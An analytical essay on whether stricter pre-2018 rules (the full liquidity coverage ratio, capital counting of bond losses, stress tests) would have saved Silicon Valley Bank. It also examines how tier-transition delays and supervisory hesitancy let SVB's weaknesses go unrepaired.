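The liquid assets include cash, Treasury bonds, and government-backed mortgage bonds. The outflows are the withdrawals regulators assume, minus the cash the bank would collect. They assume that businesses withdraw 25 or 40 percent of the deposits they use in their daily operations, according to Duffie's talk on liquidity regulation, *Silicon Valley Bank and Beyond*. A bank passes if its liquid assets are at least 100 percent of its outflows. Under the reduced version, the bank first multiplies its outflows by 0.7.

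Federal Reserve staff calculated both versions for SVB's last twelve months, using liquidity data the bank had reported to them. The results for six of those months are below.

| Month-end | Full LCR | Reduced LCR |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 99.3% | 102.1% |
| June 2022 | 89.5% | 101.8% |
| September 2022 | 73.2% | 102.5% |
| December 2022 | 90.8% | 103.1% |
| January 2023 | 87.2% | 102.7% |
| February 2023 | 82.6% | 102.5% |

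SVB would have failed the full version in all twelve months. The shortfall would have been about 9 percent ($8 billion) in December and 17 percent ($14 billion) in February. These figures imply that SVB had about $66 billion of liquid assets in February against assumed outflows of about $80 billion. Staff thought the true need was larger, because banks generally keep a margin above 100 percent.

SVB would have passed the reduced version every month, and by a wider margin than the table suggests. Dividing December's 90.8 percent by 0.7 gives about 130 percent, not 103. The difference probably arises because the LCR rule limits how much of a subsidiary's surplus liquid assets its parent company can count. Nearly all of SVB's assets were in the bank itself, so liquid assets beyond the bank's own reduced requirement added little to the group's ratio.

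Much therefore depends on which version the old rules would have applied. SVB would have faced the full ratio, because its foreign exposure had been above the old $10 billion threshold since 2020. Econbrowser's *SVB, SIFIs, Dodd-Frank, EGRRCPA, HQLA and the LCR*, a post on an economics blog, describes the early industry argument that SVB would have faced only the reduced version, which would have been true of a purely domestic bank of its size.

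In *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, also assumed that the full ratio would have applied, but for the wrong reason. He cited SVB's having more than $50 billion in assets, which was the general threshold for enhanced standards, not the threshold for the full ratio. His point that SVB could have qualified for the reduced version by cutting its foreign exposure was better supported. SVB would have had a good reason to try, and if it had succeeded, it would already have met the old LCR's requirements.

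Russo cites two outside analysts' estimates of the full ratio. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, got 101 percent assuming outflows of $52 billion and 75 percent assuming $70 billion. Greg Feldberg of Yale got 75 percent. The Federal Reserve's figures mostly fall between these estimates and rest on better data. Still, the same bank can pass or fail depending on how an analyst classifies its deposits.

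The old rules would probably also have applied a longer-term test, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's funding with its assets over a year. SVB would have passed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) explains that the ratio treated most deposits as 90 or 95 percent stable.

### Liquid assets against the run

If SVB had met the full LCR exactly at the end of February, it would have held about $80 billion of liquid assets instead of $66 billion. On paper, either amount would have covered the $42 billion that customers withdrew on Thursday, 9 March, but would have fallen far short of covering the further $100 billion that management expected to lose on Friday. At Thursday's average pace, the extra $14 billion would have lasted about three hours.

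Russo calculated that SVB would have needed a liquidity coverage ratio of 200 percent to survive, but he relied on an outflow estimate of $71 billion. With the Federal Reserve's figure, the ratio needed is about 175 percent. His conclusion still holds, because no American bank faced a requirement close to that.

Russo also estimated how much a full LCR would have reduced the risk of SVB running out of liquid assets while still solvent. He modeled quarterly deposit growth with a bell curve fitted to SVB's history since 2001. For a stressed quarter, he assumed zero average growth and twice the usual standard deviation. Under those assumptions, withdrawals had a 0.7 percent chance of exceeding the bank's liquid assets, and a full LCR would have cut that chance by about 0.6 percentage points. Russo presents this benefit as negligible, but on his own figures the larger buffer removes nearly all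 of the risk. A bell curve also describes bank runs poorly. Under the curve fitted to normal times, the outflow SVB faced in March 2023 was more than 23 standard deviations from the average.

Duffie makes the case against the LCR more convincingly. He argues that a large uninsured depositor who hears that a bank is in danger will move everything almost at once, so a realistic rule would assume that close to 100 percent of such deposits leave. At SVB this would have meant liquid assets of roughly $156 billion, about three quarters of the balance sheet. (He also says that more money left SVB in one day than the LCR allowed for in a month. On the Federal Reserve's figures, this is true of the $100 billion expected on Friday but not of Thursday's $42 billion.)

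Duffie accepts that banks can't realistically hold so much idle money, and would instead let them count loans already pledged at the Federal Reserve's discount window. So the common claim that no reasonable liquidity rule could cover a run like SVB's is a little too strong. It holds for rules like the old ones, which made banks rely on their own liquid assets.

The LCR had another weakness that mattered at SVB. As the Congressional Research Service points out, Treasury bonds get the best treatment under the ratio whatever has happened to their market value. A ten-year Treasury bond counts in full at its current price, just as cash does, even if selling it would mean booking a large loss. SVB could have filled a $14 billion gap in 2021 with the same sort of long bonds it was already buying. If those bonds had then lost a fifth of their value, like the ten-year bond in the earlier example,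 the bank would have been about $2.8 billion worse off than if it had kept the money in cash.

The old rule, the LCR, would have required SVB to be able to turn its liquid assets into cash and to test this from time to time, and SVB clearly lacked that practice. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that the bank's limited capacity to turn assets into cash came to light in November 2021, and that SVB had only partly fixed the problem when it failed. British regulators have since focused on this problem. The Business Times' *Bank of England moves to strengthen lenders' crisis readiness* reports that proposals from March 2026 leave the required amount of liquid assets unchanged and concentrate on making sure that those assets "really are usable in the event of a run".

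### Which bond losses would have counted as capital losses

SVB's regulatory capital looked healthy until the end. The main measure is the ratio of common equity tier 1 (CET1), roughly the shareholders' money after deductions, to assets weighted for risk. The weights mostly reflect the risk of default, so safe government bonds count for little or nothing. At the end of 2022 SVB had $13.7 billion of CET1, or 12.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It needed 4.5 percent, plus another 2.5 percent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses.

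From 2021, the same $10 billion foreign exposure test would have required SVB to include losses on available-for-sale bonds in this figure. The Congressional Research Service noted soon after the failure that smaller banks could already leave such losses out before the 2018 law. That is true of most smaller banks, but SVB's foreign business would have disqualified it.

SVB's available-for-sale bonds had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion. After tax and some other adjustments, counting that loss would have reduced CET1 capital by $1.9 billion and lowered the CET1 ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still more than three percentage points above SVB's 7 percent requirement. The old rules would also have imposed a leverage ratio requirement, which ignores risk weights, and the Federal Reserve estimates that SVB would have met that too. A further requirement to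 calculate capital using the bank's own risk models would not yet have taken effect in March 2023.

Most of SVB's losses were on held-to-maturity bonds, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted those losses. Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, emphasized that no bank held capital against them. Starling's reviewers found that SVB's total securities losses exceeded its capital. If capital here means its $15.5 billion of equity, the held-to-maturity losses were at least $13 billion, five times the losses that the old rules would have counted.

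If regulators had also deducted those losses, with the same allowance for tax, SVB's CET1 would have fallen to about $2 billion at most, less than 2 percent of risk-weighted assets and far below the legal minimum. Such a rule would have exposed the bank's condition in 2022, but it did not exist before tailoring either.

Counting losses only on available-for-sale bonds might even have made things worse. Rosengren and Comati (2026), in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, trace SVB's use of the held-to-maturity label back to June 2014, when the bank moved $5.4 billion of securities into that category. They believe managers favored the label when rates were expected to rise. If losses on available-for-sale bonds had reduced SVB's regulatory capital from 2021, managers would have had one more reason to label bonds held-to-maturity. Rosengren and Comati argue, however, that the visible losses would have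 drawn attention to the larger held-to-maturity portfolio and raised doubts about whether SVB could keep those bonds until they matured. Both effects seem plausible, and which was stronger would have depended on how hard examiners pressed the bank.

A better argument for the old capital rule is that it would have made SVB count its losses earlier. SVB's regulatory capital excluded an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion on some of its bonds until the bank sold them, and SVB announced the sale on the same day that it asked investors for new capital. Under the old rule, nearly all of that loss would already have been included in the published capital ratio, gradually from early 2022, and SVB might have raised new capital in a calmer market. But a bank reporting a ratio of 10.4 percent against a requirement of 7 percent would have been under no legal pressure to do so. Investors could also already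 see these losses in SVB's financial statements, where they reduced equity.

### Three stress tests that SVB never took

Under the old rules, SVB would have submitted its first capital plan by April 2019 and taken the Federal Reserve's stress test every year from 2020, completing three tests before it failed. Under the new rules, its first stress test was due in 2024.

Three more stress tests would probably not have exposed the risk of SVB's long bonds. The Congressional Research Service reports that the severe scenario for 2022, the year when rates rose sharply, had Treasury rates falling and staying very low. Long bonds gain value when rates fall, so SVB's portfolio would have improved its results in that test, and its relatively small loan book would have limited its losses from defaults. The 2020 and 2021 tests probably offered no better warning, since the Federal Reserve designs its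 severe scenario around a deep recession, when interest rates usually fall. The tests also measured capital, so they would not have shown what happens when depositors leave.

Rosengren and Comati write that any stress test with significantly higher interest rates would probably have forced large changes at SVB. They are very likely right, but the old rules did not guarantee such a test. The Federal Reserve used more scenarios before the 2018 law than after it, and one of the extra scenarios could have featured rising rates. Nobody knows whether one would have done so in those years.

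SVB would also have had to run its own stress tests twice a year, including scenarios built around its particular weaknesses. This was in theory the most suitable tool, because a bank full of long-term bonds ought to test for rising interest rates, but the same managers would have designed the tests. They had run such tests every year from 2014 to 2018 while the bank's bond holdings grew, and when other internal models produced bad results in 2022, they changed the assumptions.

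The remaining duties would have done little. SVB's parent company would have had to file a resolution plan, but probably a shortened one focused on its nonbank businesses, which made up less than 2 percent of the group. The old regime also limited a bank's exposure to any single borrower or trading partner, but SVB's problem was its dependence on an entire industry. SVB would have had to run internal liquidity tests monthly instead of quarterly. It would also have had to monitor its collateral every week, which might have left it better prepared to borrow from the discount window.

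### Whether SVB would have become a different bank

It is unrealistic to assume, as the comparison has so far, that SVB would have grown in the same way under stricter rules and then failed them. A bank subject to the full LCR had to publish its ratio every quarter, so SVB would have had to report 99 percent in March 2022, 90 percent in June and 73 percent in September to customers who talked to one another constantly. Any sensible management would have kept the ratio from falling that low.

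The shortfall would also have been easy to avoid. SVB took in $88 billion of new deposits in 2021. Keeping another $14 billion in cash instead of buying bonds at 1.5 percent would have cost about $210 million a year in lost interest. SVB's managers, whose pay depended on short-term earnings, had no reason to give up that money voluntarily, but a binding rule would have left them little choice. In March 2023, the extra cash could have replaced two thirds of the $21 billion bond sale that started the panic, although spending it would have pushed the ratio below 100 percent again.

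Rosengren and Comati find it hard to imagine that SVB could have kept the same risk profile under the old standards. They show that for a decade, the uninsured share of its deposits was close to the 99th percentile among banks with $10 billion to $250 billion in assets, and the share of its assets held in securities was at about the 95th. Examiners who looked more closely at almost any time in those years would have found something to worry about. However, they also believe that examiners had ample opportunity to demand changes without the stricter rules, which somewhat weakens the case that the missing rules were decisive.

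However, SVB could have met all the old requirements and still had the combination of uninsured deposits and long-term bonds that destroyed it, since the requirements limited neither. Quarles adds that some unlikely people agree with him. He cites a working group chaired by Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC who disliked the 2018 changes, which concluded that they were not relevant to the failure. He also quotes Barney Frank, a sponsor of the Dodd-Frank Act, as saying that they "had no impact". Frank's opinion deserves less weight because he was a director of Signature Bank, which had benefited from the higher threshold in Congress's law and failed the same weekend.

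The Barr review is more cautious than many people who cite it. In 2026 the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Bowman whose signatories call the looser rules a key contributor to the failures. The Federal Reserve concluded that the changes "combined to create a weaker regulatory framework for a firm like SVBFG" (SVB's parent company), and that the old requirements "may have resulted in" more capital and liquidity. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, by a think tank that supported the 2018 law, emphasizes the Fed's concession that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". The two statements are compatible because stricter rules could have made the bank safer without preventing its failure. The Tribune reports that Starling more recently found that tailoring did not cause the delays in supervision, but that is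 a separate matter from what the written rules would have required.

Of the relaxed requirements, the full LCR had the best chance of changing the outcome. It could have done so only in 2021, by making SVB keep more of its new deposits in cash, and only if the bank had not reduced its foreign exposure to escape the rule. Applied to the balance sheet of March 2023, the full LCR would have delayed the failure by a few hours. The reduced LCR would not have changed the outcome.

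If SVB had been required to count losses on available-for-sale bonds in its capital, some bad news would have come out a year earlier, and the share sale might have happened earlier too, but the bank would have remained well above its capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's stress tests would probably have missed the danger because they tested for the wrong movement in interest rates. The bank's own tests could have caught it only if someone had stopped managers from choosing convenient assumptions. A resolution plan for the parent company would not have prevented the bank's failure. Together, the old rules would more likely than not have left SVB exposed to a run, though with more cash and less time to hide its losses.

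## The delay between crossing a threshold and meeting stricter rules

When SVB failed in March 2023, some of the Federal Reserve's lighter rules for its tier did not yet apply to it. Its assets had passed $100 billion more than two years earlier, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. The 2019 framework kept some requirements for banks of SVB's size but gave each bank a long time to meet them, and SVB more than doubled in size during that time.

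### How SVB changed tier

A bank enters Category IV when its assets, averaged over four quarters, reach $100 billion. A bank that reported $80 billion, $92 billion, $106 billion and $122 billion at the end of four successive quarters would average exactly $100 billion, so it would enter Category IV only when it already had $122 billion.

SVB's assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, and their four-quarter average passed that threshold in the second quarter of 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. By then the bank had about $161 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve says SVB moved to large-bank supervision in February 2021. The inspector general's second-quarter date fits the averaging rule better, and February may be when staff began to treat SVB as a large bank.

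The stricter rules applied to SVB in stages after it entered the tier. It had to follow the capital planning rule from January 2022 and the Category IV liquidity rules, including the internal liquidity stress test, from the third quarter of that year. The wait for the Federal Reserve's own stress test was longer. A bank that crosses the threshold by 30 September has to comply from 1 January of the second calendar year afterward, which was 2023 for SVB. But the Federal Reserve tests Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test was due in 2024. The result would have set the size of SVB's "stress capital buffer", an extra capital requirement, from October 2024. SVB had been filing the data reports for these tests since 2021.

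The reduced liquidity coverage ratio had a separate timetable because it also depended on a bank's short-term wholesale funding. It would have applied to SVB only from the fourth quarter of 2023.

SVB also had to change examiners. The Federal Reserve supervises banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets in its regional portfolio and larger ones in another, where each bank has a dedicated team. SVB was the first bank to move up from the regional portfolio since the Dodd-Frank standards began, and the Federal Reserve had no written procedure for the move until December 2021. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more examiners in March 2021. The Board approved six in May for that year's staffing forecast and six in June for the next year's. The San Francisco Fed chose a lead examiner in June 2021 but did not complete the team until August 2022. Supervisors spent 24,719 hours on SVB in 2022,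 up from 6,872 in 2020.

Meanwhile, the regional team finished its annual ratings in May and July 2021, again rating the bank and its parent company satisfactory. The new team began work on its first ratings that autumn, but officials postponed them to gather more evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary chapter of the Barr review, concedes that the recent satisfactory ratings made downgrades harder in practice. SVB received its first large-bank ratings on 17 August 2022.

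| Date | Event | Months since SVB passed $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Assets first exceed $100 billion | 0 |
| June 2021 | Four-quarter average above $100 billion; SVB in Category IV | 6 |
| January 2022 | Capital planning rule and monthly liquidity reports begin | 13 |
| July 2022 | Category IV liquidity rules begin | 19 |
| August 2022 | Examination team complete; first large-bank ratings | 20 |
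| December 2022 | Wholesale funding reaches $50 billion | 24 |
| **March 2023** | **SVB fails** | **27** |
| October 2023 | Reduced LCR would have applied | 34 |
| 2024 | First Federal Reserve stress test due | 37 or more |
| October 2024 | Stress capital buffer would have applied | 46 |

### How far a bank can grow while it waits

A simple formula gives a bank's size on the day a delayed rule takes effect:

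Size when the rule binds = threshold × (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, according to Risk.net's *SVB failure signals Fed's need for a speed rethink*. That is an average growth factor of about 1.72 per year (the square root of 211/71). If stricter rules took effect one year after a bank crossed a $100 billion threshold, a bank growing at that rate would have about $172 billion in assets by the time they applied.

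Few banks grow like this. Comati, in *Anatomy of a Supervisory Failure*, a short companion to his paper with Rosengren, calculates that SVB grew almost 20-fold between early 2009 and its failure, while other insured banks grew by 70 percent. The 70 percent works out at roughly 4 percent a year. The same delay has very different effects at the two speeds:

| Delay | Size of a bank growing 4 percent a year | Size of a bank growing 72 percent a year |
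|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $102 billion | $131 billion |
| 1 year | $104 billion | $172 billion |
| 2 years | $108 billion | $297 billion |

For the typical bank, even a two-year phase-in is harmless by this measure. But a bank growing at SVB's pace would go from $100 billion to $250 billion and enter Category III in about 20 months. SVB's wait for its first stress test, counted from mid-2021, was at least 30 months, so a bank growing that fast could pass through Category IV without taking a stress test there.

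The formula assumes steady growth, but SVB's assets grew by about 60 percent in 2020 and nearly 90 percent in 2021, then stopped growing. The bank had $217 billion in assets in March 2022, about $211 billion in August and $209 billion at the end of the year. The formula would have predicted about $237 billion for July 2022, when the liquidity rules took effect. So the delay let SVB become much larger only during the first year or so. In 2022 the harm came from lost time, since the bank's bonds were losing value and customers had started to withdraw their deposits.

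### Batista's hidden grace periods

Pedro Batista, a banking law lecturer at the University of Leeds, thinks this delay is the main weakness of tiered supervision, a case he summarizes in *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He accepts that a $30 billion bank should not face the same oversight as a giant global bank. He is concerned about the time between supervisors recognizing a problem and something forcing the bank to fix it. While a bank changes tier, new standards phase in, old ratings can carry over, the first ratings under the new system may come late, and examiners may treat serious weaknesses as matters to fix over time. The bank therefore keeps much of the tolerance it had before, even though it is formally under stricter oversight. Batista calls this a "hidden grace period" and argues that it does the most damage when a bank is growing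 fast and already getting weaker.

Batista uses SVB as his evidence, and the timeline supports most of what he says. Examiners began reviewing SVB's liquidity planning in August 2021 and found basic flaws in its internal stress tests. The rule requiring those tests took effect almost a year later, and SVB then failed them repeatedly. This delay probably did the most harm, because in the summer of 2021 SVB could still have built a larger cash buffer from new deposits. A year later, it would have had to sell bonds at a loss or borrow to do so.

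The other delays in the rules probably mattered less, since SVB would have met the reduced liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requirement and the Federal Reserve's stress test would probably have missed the danger from rising rates.

Only part of the delay was hidden from the public. Any investor could have found the dates for the rules in published regulations. The staffing gap and the postponed ratings were hidden because the Federal Reserve keeps its ratings of individual banks confidential. Outsiders could not have known that SVB's large-bank examiners had considered a low rating in autumn 2021 and put it off.

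Batista also argues that delay changes incentives, since managers can keep growing the bank and put off painful changes until the stricter rules fully apply. The SVB record supports this claim less well. The bank grew because investors were pouring money into its customers, and it stopped growing in 2022, with two years of the transition left. Its managers may well have welcomed the extra time, but the delay does not appear to have driven the growth.

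### Why banks get time to comply

A phase-in gives banks time to prepare for stricter rules. A bank cannot run a credible liquidity stress test until it has data on how different kinds of depositors behave, models that use the data, and staff who are independent of the people whose decisions they check. A phase-in also avoids waste when growth is temporary. If one customer deposits $10 billion for a few months, the bank has time to shrink again before it must build an expensive compliance program that it would soon take apart.

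Neither reason fits SVB very well. Its managers began discussing the move to large-bank supervision with examiners around the end of 2017, when the threshold was still $50 billion. After the 2018 law passed, the Federal Reserve raised its supervisory threshold to $100 billion, and SVB made no plan to prepare for the stricter standards. The Federal Reserve estimates that the higher threshold delayed heightened supervision of SVB by at least three years. In 2020 the bank hired a consultant to assess whether it was ready. SVB therefore knew well in advance roughly what the next tier would require, though for a while it had reason to think those requirements would no longer apply. Its growth didn't look temporary by June 2021 either, since SVB would have had to shed 38 percent of its assets to get back under $100 billion.

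Because building systems takes time, preparation should start early. One Reserve Bank official suggested to the Federal Reserve OIG that regional examiners should be able to call in more expertise earlier, for instance when a growing bank reaches $75 billion. This would give a bank growing 4 percent a year more than seven years to prepare before it crossed the threshold, but a bank growing at SVB's pace only about six months. Any fixed size trigger gives the least time to the fastest-growing banks, which most need an early start.

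Regulators could instead start the phase-in period when a bank is on course to cross the threshold before that period ends. SVB had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, up from just over $50 billion two years before. Another two years at that rate would have taken it to about $100 billion. A two-year projection would have started SVB's preparation about a year before it crossed the threshold and 18 months before it formally entered Category IV. Batista similarly proposes that regulators tie supervisory triggers more directly to growth and funding, although he does not offer a detailed scheme. The drawback of starting early is that some banks would pay to prepare for a tier they never reach.

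### What supervisors could do without the new rules

Supervision continues during a phase-in. The 2018 law left examiners' ordinary powers intact, and Rosengren and Comati argue that examiners had reason to use them long before SVB reached $100 billion in assets. At the end of 2009, the bank had $12.8 billion in assets and $6.3 billion in demand deposits, mostly uninsured, and it held as much in securities as in loans. On this view, the 2021 transition came far too late to be the main problem, because SVB had been funding itself and investing this way for more than a decade.

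Rosengren and Comati's best example is SVB's purchase of Boston Private, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets and, like SVB, many large uninsured deposits. SVB applied to buy it in February 2021, and the Federal Reserve Board approved the purchase that June, the month SVB entered Category IV. Rosengren and Comati think the Board should have required a full liquidity stress test, to Category IV standards, as a condition of approval. Their argument is persuasive because SVB needed the Board's approval, the standards already existed, and a condition on one merger would not have needed a new rule or a shorter phase-in.

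Hernández de Cos (2026), who heads the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, notes in *The quest for supervisory effectiveness* that the banks that got into trouble in March 2023 met their capital requirements and in some cases their liquidity requirements too. He attributes their trouble mainly to poor governance, weak risk management and unsustainable business models. If he is right, applying the numerical requirements earlier would not have been enough. But SVB's change of tier also delayed scrutiny of its management. The new supervisory team did not start its main review of governance until March 2022, and it then found that the board of directors was not overseeing managers effectively.

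Supervisors had the legal power to act earlier, but the threshold influenced when they felt free to use it. Interviewees told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that policymakers and senior Board officials worried that examiners would "pull forward" the stricter standards before SVB was subject to them. The inspector general's interviewees described the same worry, and one spoke of a constant "tug of war" with the industry. The worry reflects a fair principle, that a bank should not have to obey a rule that does not yet apply to it. But examiners applied the principle so cautiously that the large-bank team took no part in examinations of SVB before the handover, although SVB was plainly about to come under its supervision. That supports Batista on the practical point. The grace period depended on habits and staffing as well as on the dates in the rules, so shorter phase-ins alone would not have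 removed it.

### Fast growth as a warning sign

Rapid growth like SVB's is also a warning sign in a bank of any size. The Federal Reserve OIG quotes another federal bank regulator's guidance that rapid growth can stretch managers' expertise and strain a bank's resources. One person told the inspector general that "rapid growth always exposes cracks". *Failing Banks* (2024), a statistical study by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, finds that failing banks often deteriorate visibly and that rapid asset growth is a strong signal of trouble in the medium term, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Rapid growth indicates a higher chance of failure but does not show that any particular bank will fail, so it is better used to decide which banks to examine early and closely than to impose automatic penalties.

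The Federal Reserve decides which tier a bank belongs in using a four-quarter average of its size. The faster the bank grows, the further this average falls below its current size. For a bank growing 4 percent a year, the average is about 99 percent of its current size. At SVB's pace of growth, it is about 82 percent.

Closer supervision has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that supervisors foresee most bank failures with high accuracy. Using differences in strictness during the 2008 crisis that did not depend on the banks' condition, it also finds that stricter supervisors make troubled banks recognize more of their losses and pay smaller dividends, and that failing banks close sooner. This lowers the cost to the deposit insurance fund, but the banks also lend less. The reduced lending is a good reason not to put every $70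 billion bank under large-bank supervision as a precaution. It is a much weaker reason to delay it for a bank that is growing by more than half every year, and there are few enough of those for supervisors to look at each one.

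## Why supervisors did not force repairs

The examiners who took over SVB in the summer of 2021 found serious weaknesses within months, but the bank had still not repaired most of them when it failed. The examiners' ordinary powers let them demand repairs even while the stricter rules were phasing in, so that timetable cannot fully explain the delay. The official explanations differ: Barr's 2023 review attributes the delay to looser rules and the softer supervision that came with them, while Starling's 2026 reports attribute it to older habits and confused lines of authority inside the Federal Reserve.

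### From an observation to an enforcement action

Examiners read a bank's internal reports, meet its managers and examine particular subjects. When they see a weakness, they can issue a supervisory finding, which is a confidential written demand to fix it and carries no fine. Ordinary findings are called "matters requiring attention", and urgent ones are called "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank then proposes a plan, carries it out and waits for examiners to agree that the problem is gone.

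Ratings put more pressure on a bank. Examiners grade the bank itself from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall grade, which is not an average of the six. A parent company with more than $100 billion in assets gets its own grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The possible grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". A company with a deficient grade in any area no longer counts as "well managed", and the law then restricts its expansion.

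An enforcement action goes further still. It can be informal, usually a confidential memorandum of understanding, or a formal public order, and it can restrain a bank while repairs are under way. Federal Reserve reviewers list limits on risk-taking, extra reports to the directors and an outside review as measures that examiners could have sought at SVB. Examiners can recommend an enforcement action as soon as a problem is serious enough, without trying milder steps first.

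SVB's three main problems got this far:

| | Liquidity | Governance | Interest-rate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early written criticism | March 2019 | 2018 | March 2019 |
| Main findings | Six, November 2021 | Three, May 2022 | One, November 2022 |
| Change in the bank's rating | From 1 to 2, August 2022 | From 2 to 3, August 2022 | Downgrade planned, not completed |
| Enforcement action in force at failure | None | None | None |

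### Liquidity problems that examiners found in 2021

SVB had the top liquidity rating for as long as it was in the regional portfolio, partly because the rating itself led to lighter reviews. Under the guidelines, regional examiners were to review areas that seemed low in risk or well managed only lightly. One person typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio. A brief review of standard ratios showed growing deposits and a large stock of safe bonds, which seemed to justify another brief review the following year.

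The large-bank team began its first liquidity examination in August 2021 with specialists from across the Federal Reserve System. Its letter of 2 November contained six findings, two of them urgent. The examiners criticized SVB's stress test design, deposit categories, liquidity limits and plan for raising cash in an emergency. According to the Federal Reserve, these practices fell short of both the guidance for banks of all sizes and the stricter standards for large banks. Regional examiners could therefore have made much the same findings years earlier.

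In April 2022, SVB's improved liquidity model projected a $35 billion funding gap in a 30-day crisis, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*. A month earlier, SVB would have come within 1 percent of meeting the full liquidity coverage ratio, the standardized rule that tailoring had removed. The bank's own test gave a far worse result than that rule.

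Supervisors' ratings barely reflected these problems. In August 2022, after SVB had started failing its internal stress tests, supervisors lowered the bank's liquidity rating from "strong" to "satisfactory". They rated the parent company's liquidity "conditionally meets expectations", which still counts as a pass. All six findings from November 2021 remained open when the bank failed 16 months later.

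### A governance downgrade that took nine months

Regional examiners rated SVB's management satisfactory, a 2, for 2018, 2019 and 2020, although their own letters described a bank that deserved a lower rating. In March 2019 they wrote that "significant efforts are still needed" to bring risk management into line with guidance. In 2020 they wrote that the bank's independent risk staff lacked authority, tools and resources. In May 2021 they called management "reactive as opposed to proactive" in spotting some risks. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought that a lower rating of 3 could have been justified at that point. The examiners had kept the 2 because SVB's earnings were strong and its weaknesses had not yet cost it money.

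In late 2021 the large-bank team was considering a downgrade but delayed it because it was reluctant to overturn such a recent rating, and staff at the Board in Washington waived that year's rating. After an examination of governance, supervisors issued three urgent findings on 31 May 2022: directors were not overseeing risk properly, the risk-management program did not work, and internal audit did not challenge managers. SVB had 90 days to reply. Federal Reserve reviewers judged these problems severe enough for examiners to have recommended an enforcement action at once.

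The chief risk officer vacancy shows how readily supervisors accepted effort in place of results. SVB's chief executive told them in February 2022 that the bank would replace its chief risk officer, who left in April. The bank did not fill the post until December. Supervisors could have cited the bank for violating the enhanced standards, but they chose not to after consulting Board staff, because SVB was looking for a qualified candidate.

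On 17 August 2022, supervisors downgraded the parent company's governance rating to deficient-1 and the bank's management and overall ratings to 3. A governance rating of deficient-2 would have meant that the problems already threatened the company's safety. The examination team, the San Francisco Fed's leaders, Board staff and a national committee on large banks all agreed that the problems had not reached that point. Staff then started work on a memorandum of understanding, but they had not issued it when SVB failed nearly seven months after the downgrades.

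### The interest-rate examination that did not happen

The regional examiners' letter of March 2019 mentioned weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but the ratings did not reflect them. The large-bank team then examined liquidity, capital and governance but did not review interest-rate risk, despite warnings about rising rates, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*, which reports the findings of the Federal Reserve's inspector general. Some of the warnings came from within the Federal Reserve, and the inspector general recommended reminding examination teams of the purpose of reports from the Federal Reserve's own risk and surveillance sections.

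When SVB failed, only one supervisory finding on interest rates was still open. Supervisors had issued it on 15 November 2022, eight months after rates began to rise, and it concerned the bank's models. They were also planning to lower the related rating, but Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* notes that the downgrade came too late.

The inspector general says supervisors did not force repairs because large-bank supervision tends to concentrate on risk management and its processes. An examiner working this way checks whether a bank has a sound method for measuring interest-rate risk. That check is reasonable, but in 2022 it was more urgent to compare the losses SVB's bonds had already suffered with the bank's $15.5 billion of equity. The Barr review says that in August 2022 supervisors had not yet recognized the growing danger from interest rates and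 liquidity.

The two main explanations for the delay, from Barr and Starling, mostly address why people who saw a problem hesitated to act on it. They fit the record on governance and, up to a point, on liquidity. They fit the bond losses less well because supervisors never looked closely at those losses, and even a bolder examiner would have had no findings to act on without doing so.

### What the 31 open findings were about

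Barr's review counted 31 open findings at SVB when it failed, while comparable banks had around 10, according to Blockworks. The 31 cover both the bank and its parent company as of 10 March 2023 and exclude four consumer-protection issues. The review also gives 31 for the end of 2022, although one item on its list dates from January 2023. The Federal Reserve counts 54 findings that it issued to SVB from 2019 on, including those the bank had since fixed. If that count also excludes consumer issues, SVB had closed 23 findings in about four years.

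Supervisors labelled 12 of the 31 findings "immediate". Of the 31, six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate risk, so fewer than a quarter dealt directly with the two dangers that destroyed the bank. At least 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. The findings on weak control over powerful computer accounts and on the board's failure to oversee risk were labelled "immediate", but the finding on interest-rate models had only the ordinary label. Managers who set priorities by these labels would have put interest rates behind a dozen other matters.

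The number of findings against a bank depends on how closely examiners looked as well as on how weak the bank was. Twenty-four of SVB's 31 findings date from after July 2021, when the large-bank team was due to take over. The weaknesses were already there, but more and better-qualified people started looking for them that summer. The comparison with other banks is therefore good evidence that supervisors knew SVB was unusual, but weak evidence that they knew it was in danger.

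### Who reviewed the failure

For the Barr review, published in April 2023, Federal Reserve staff had full access to internal records and interviewed colleagues, whom they did not name. Barr wrote in his cover letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

In a preliminary review published the same month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators had spotted weaknesses at SVB but had not escalated their response in time. California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation reviewed its own supervision of SVB in May. It concluded that the bank had been slow to fix its problems and that regulators had not done enough to speed it up.

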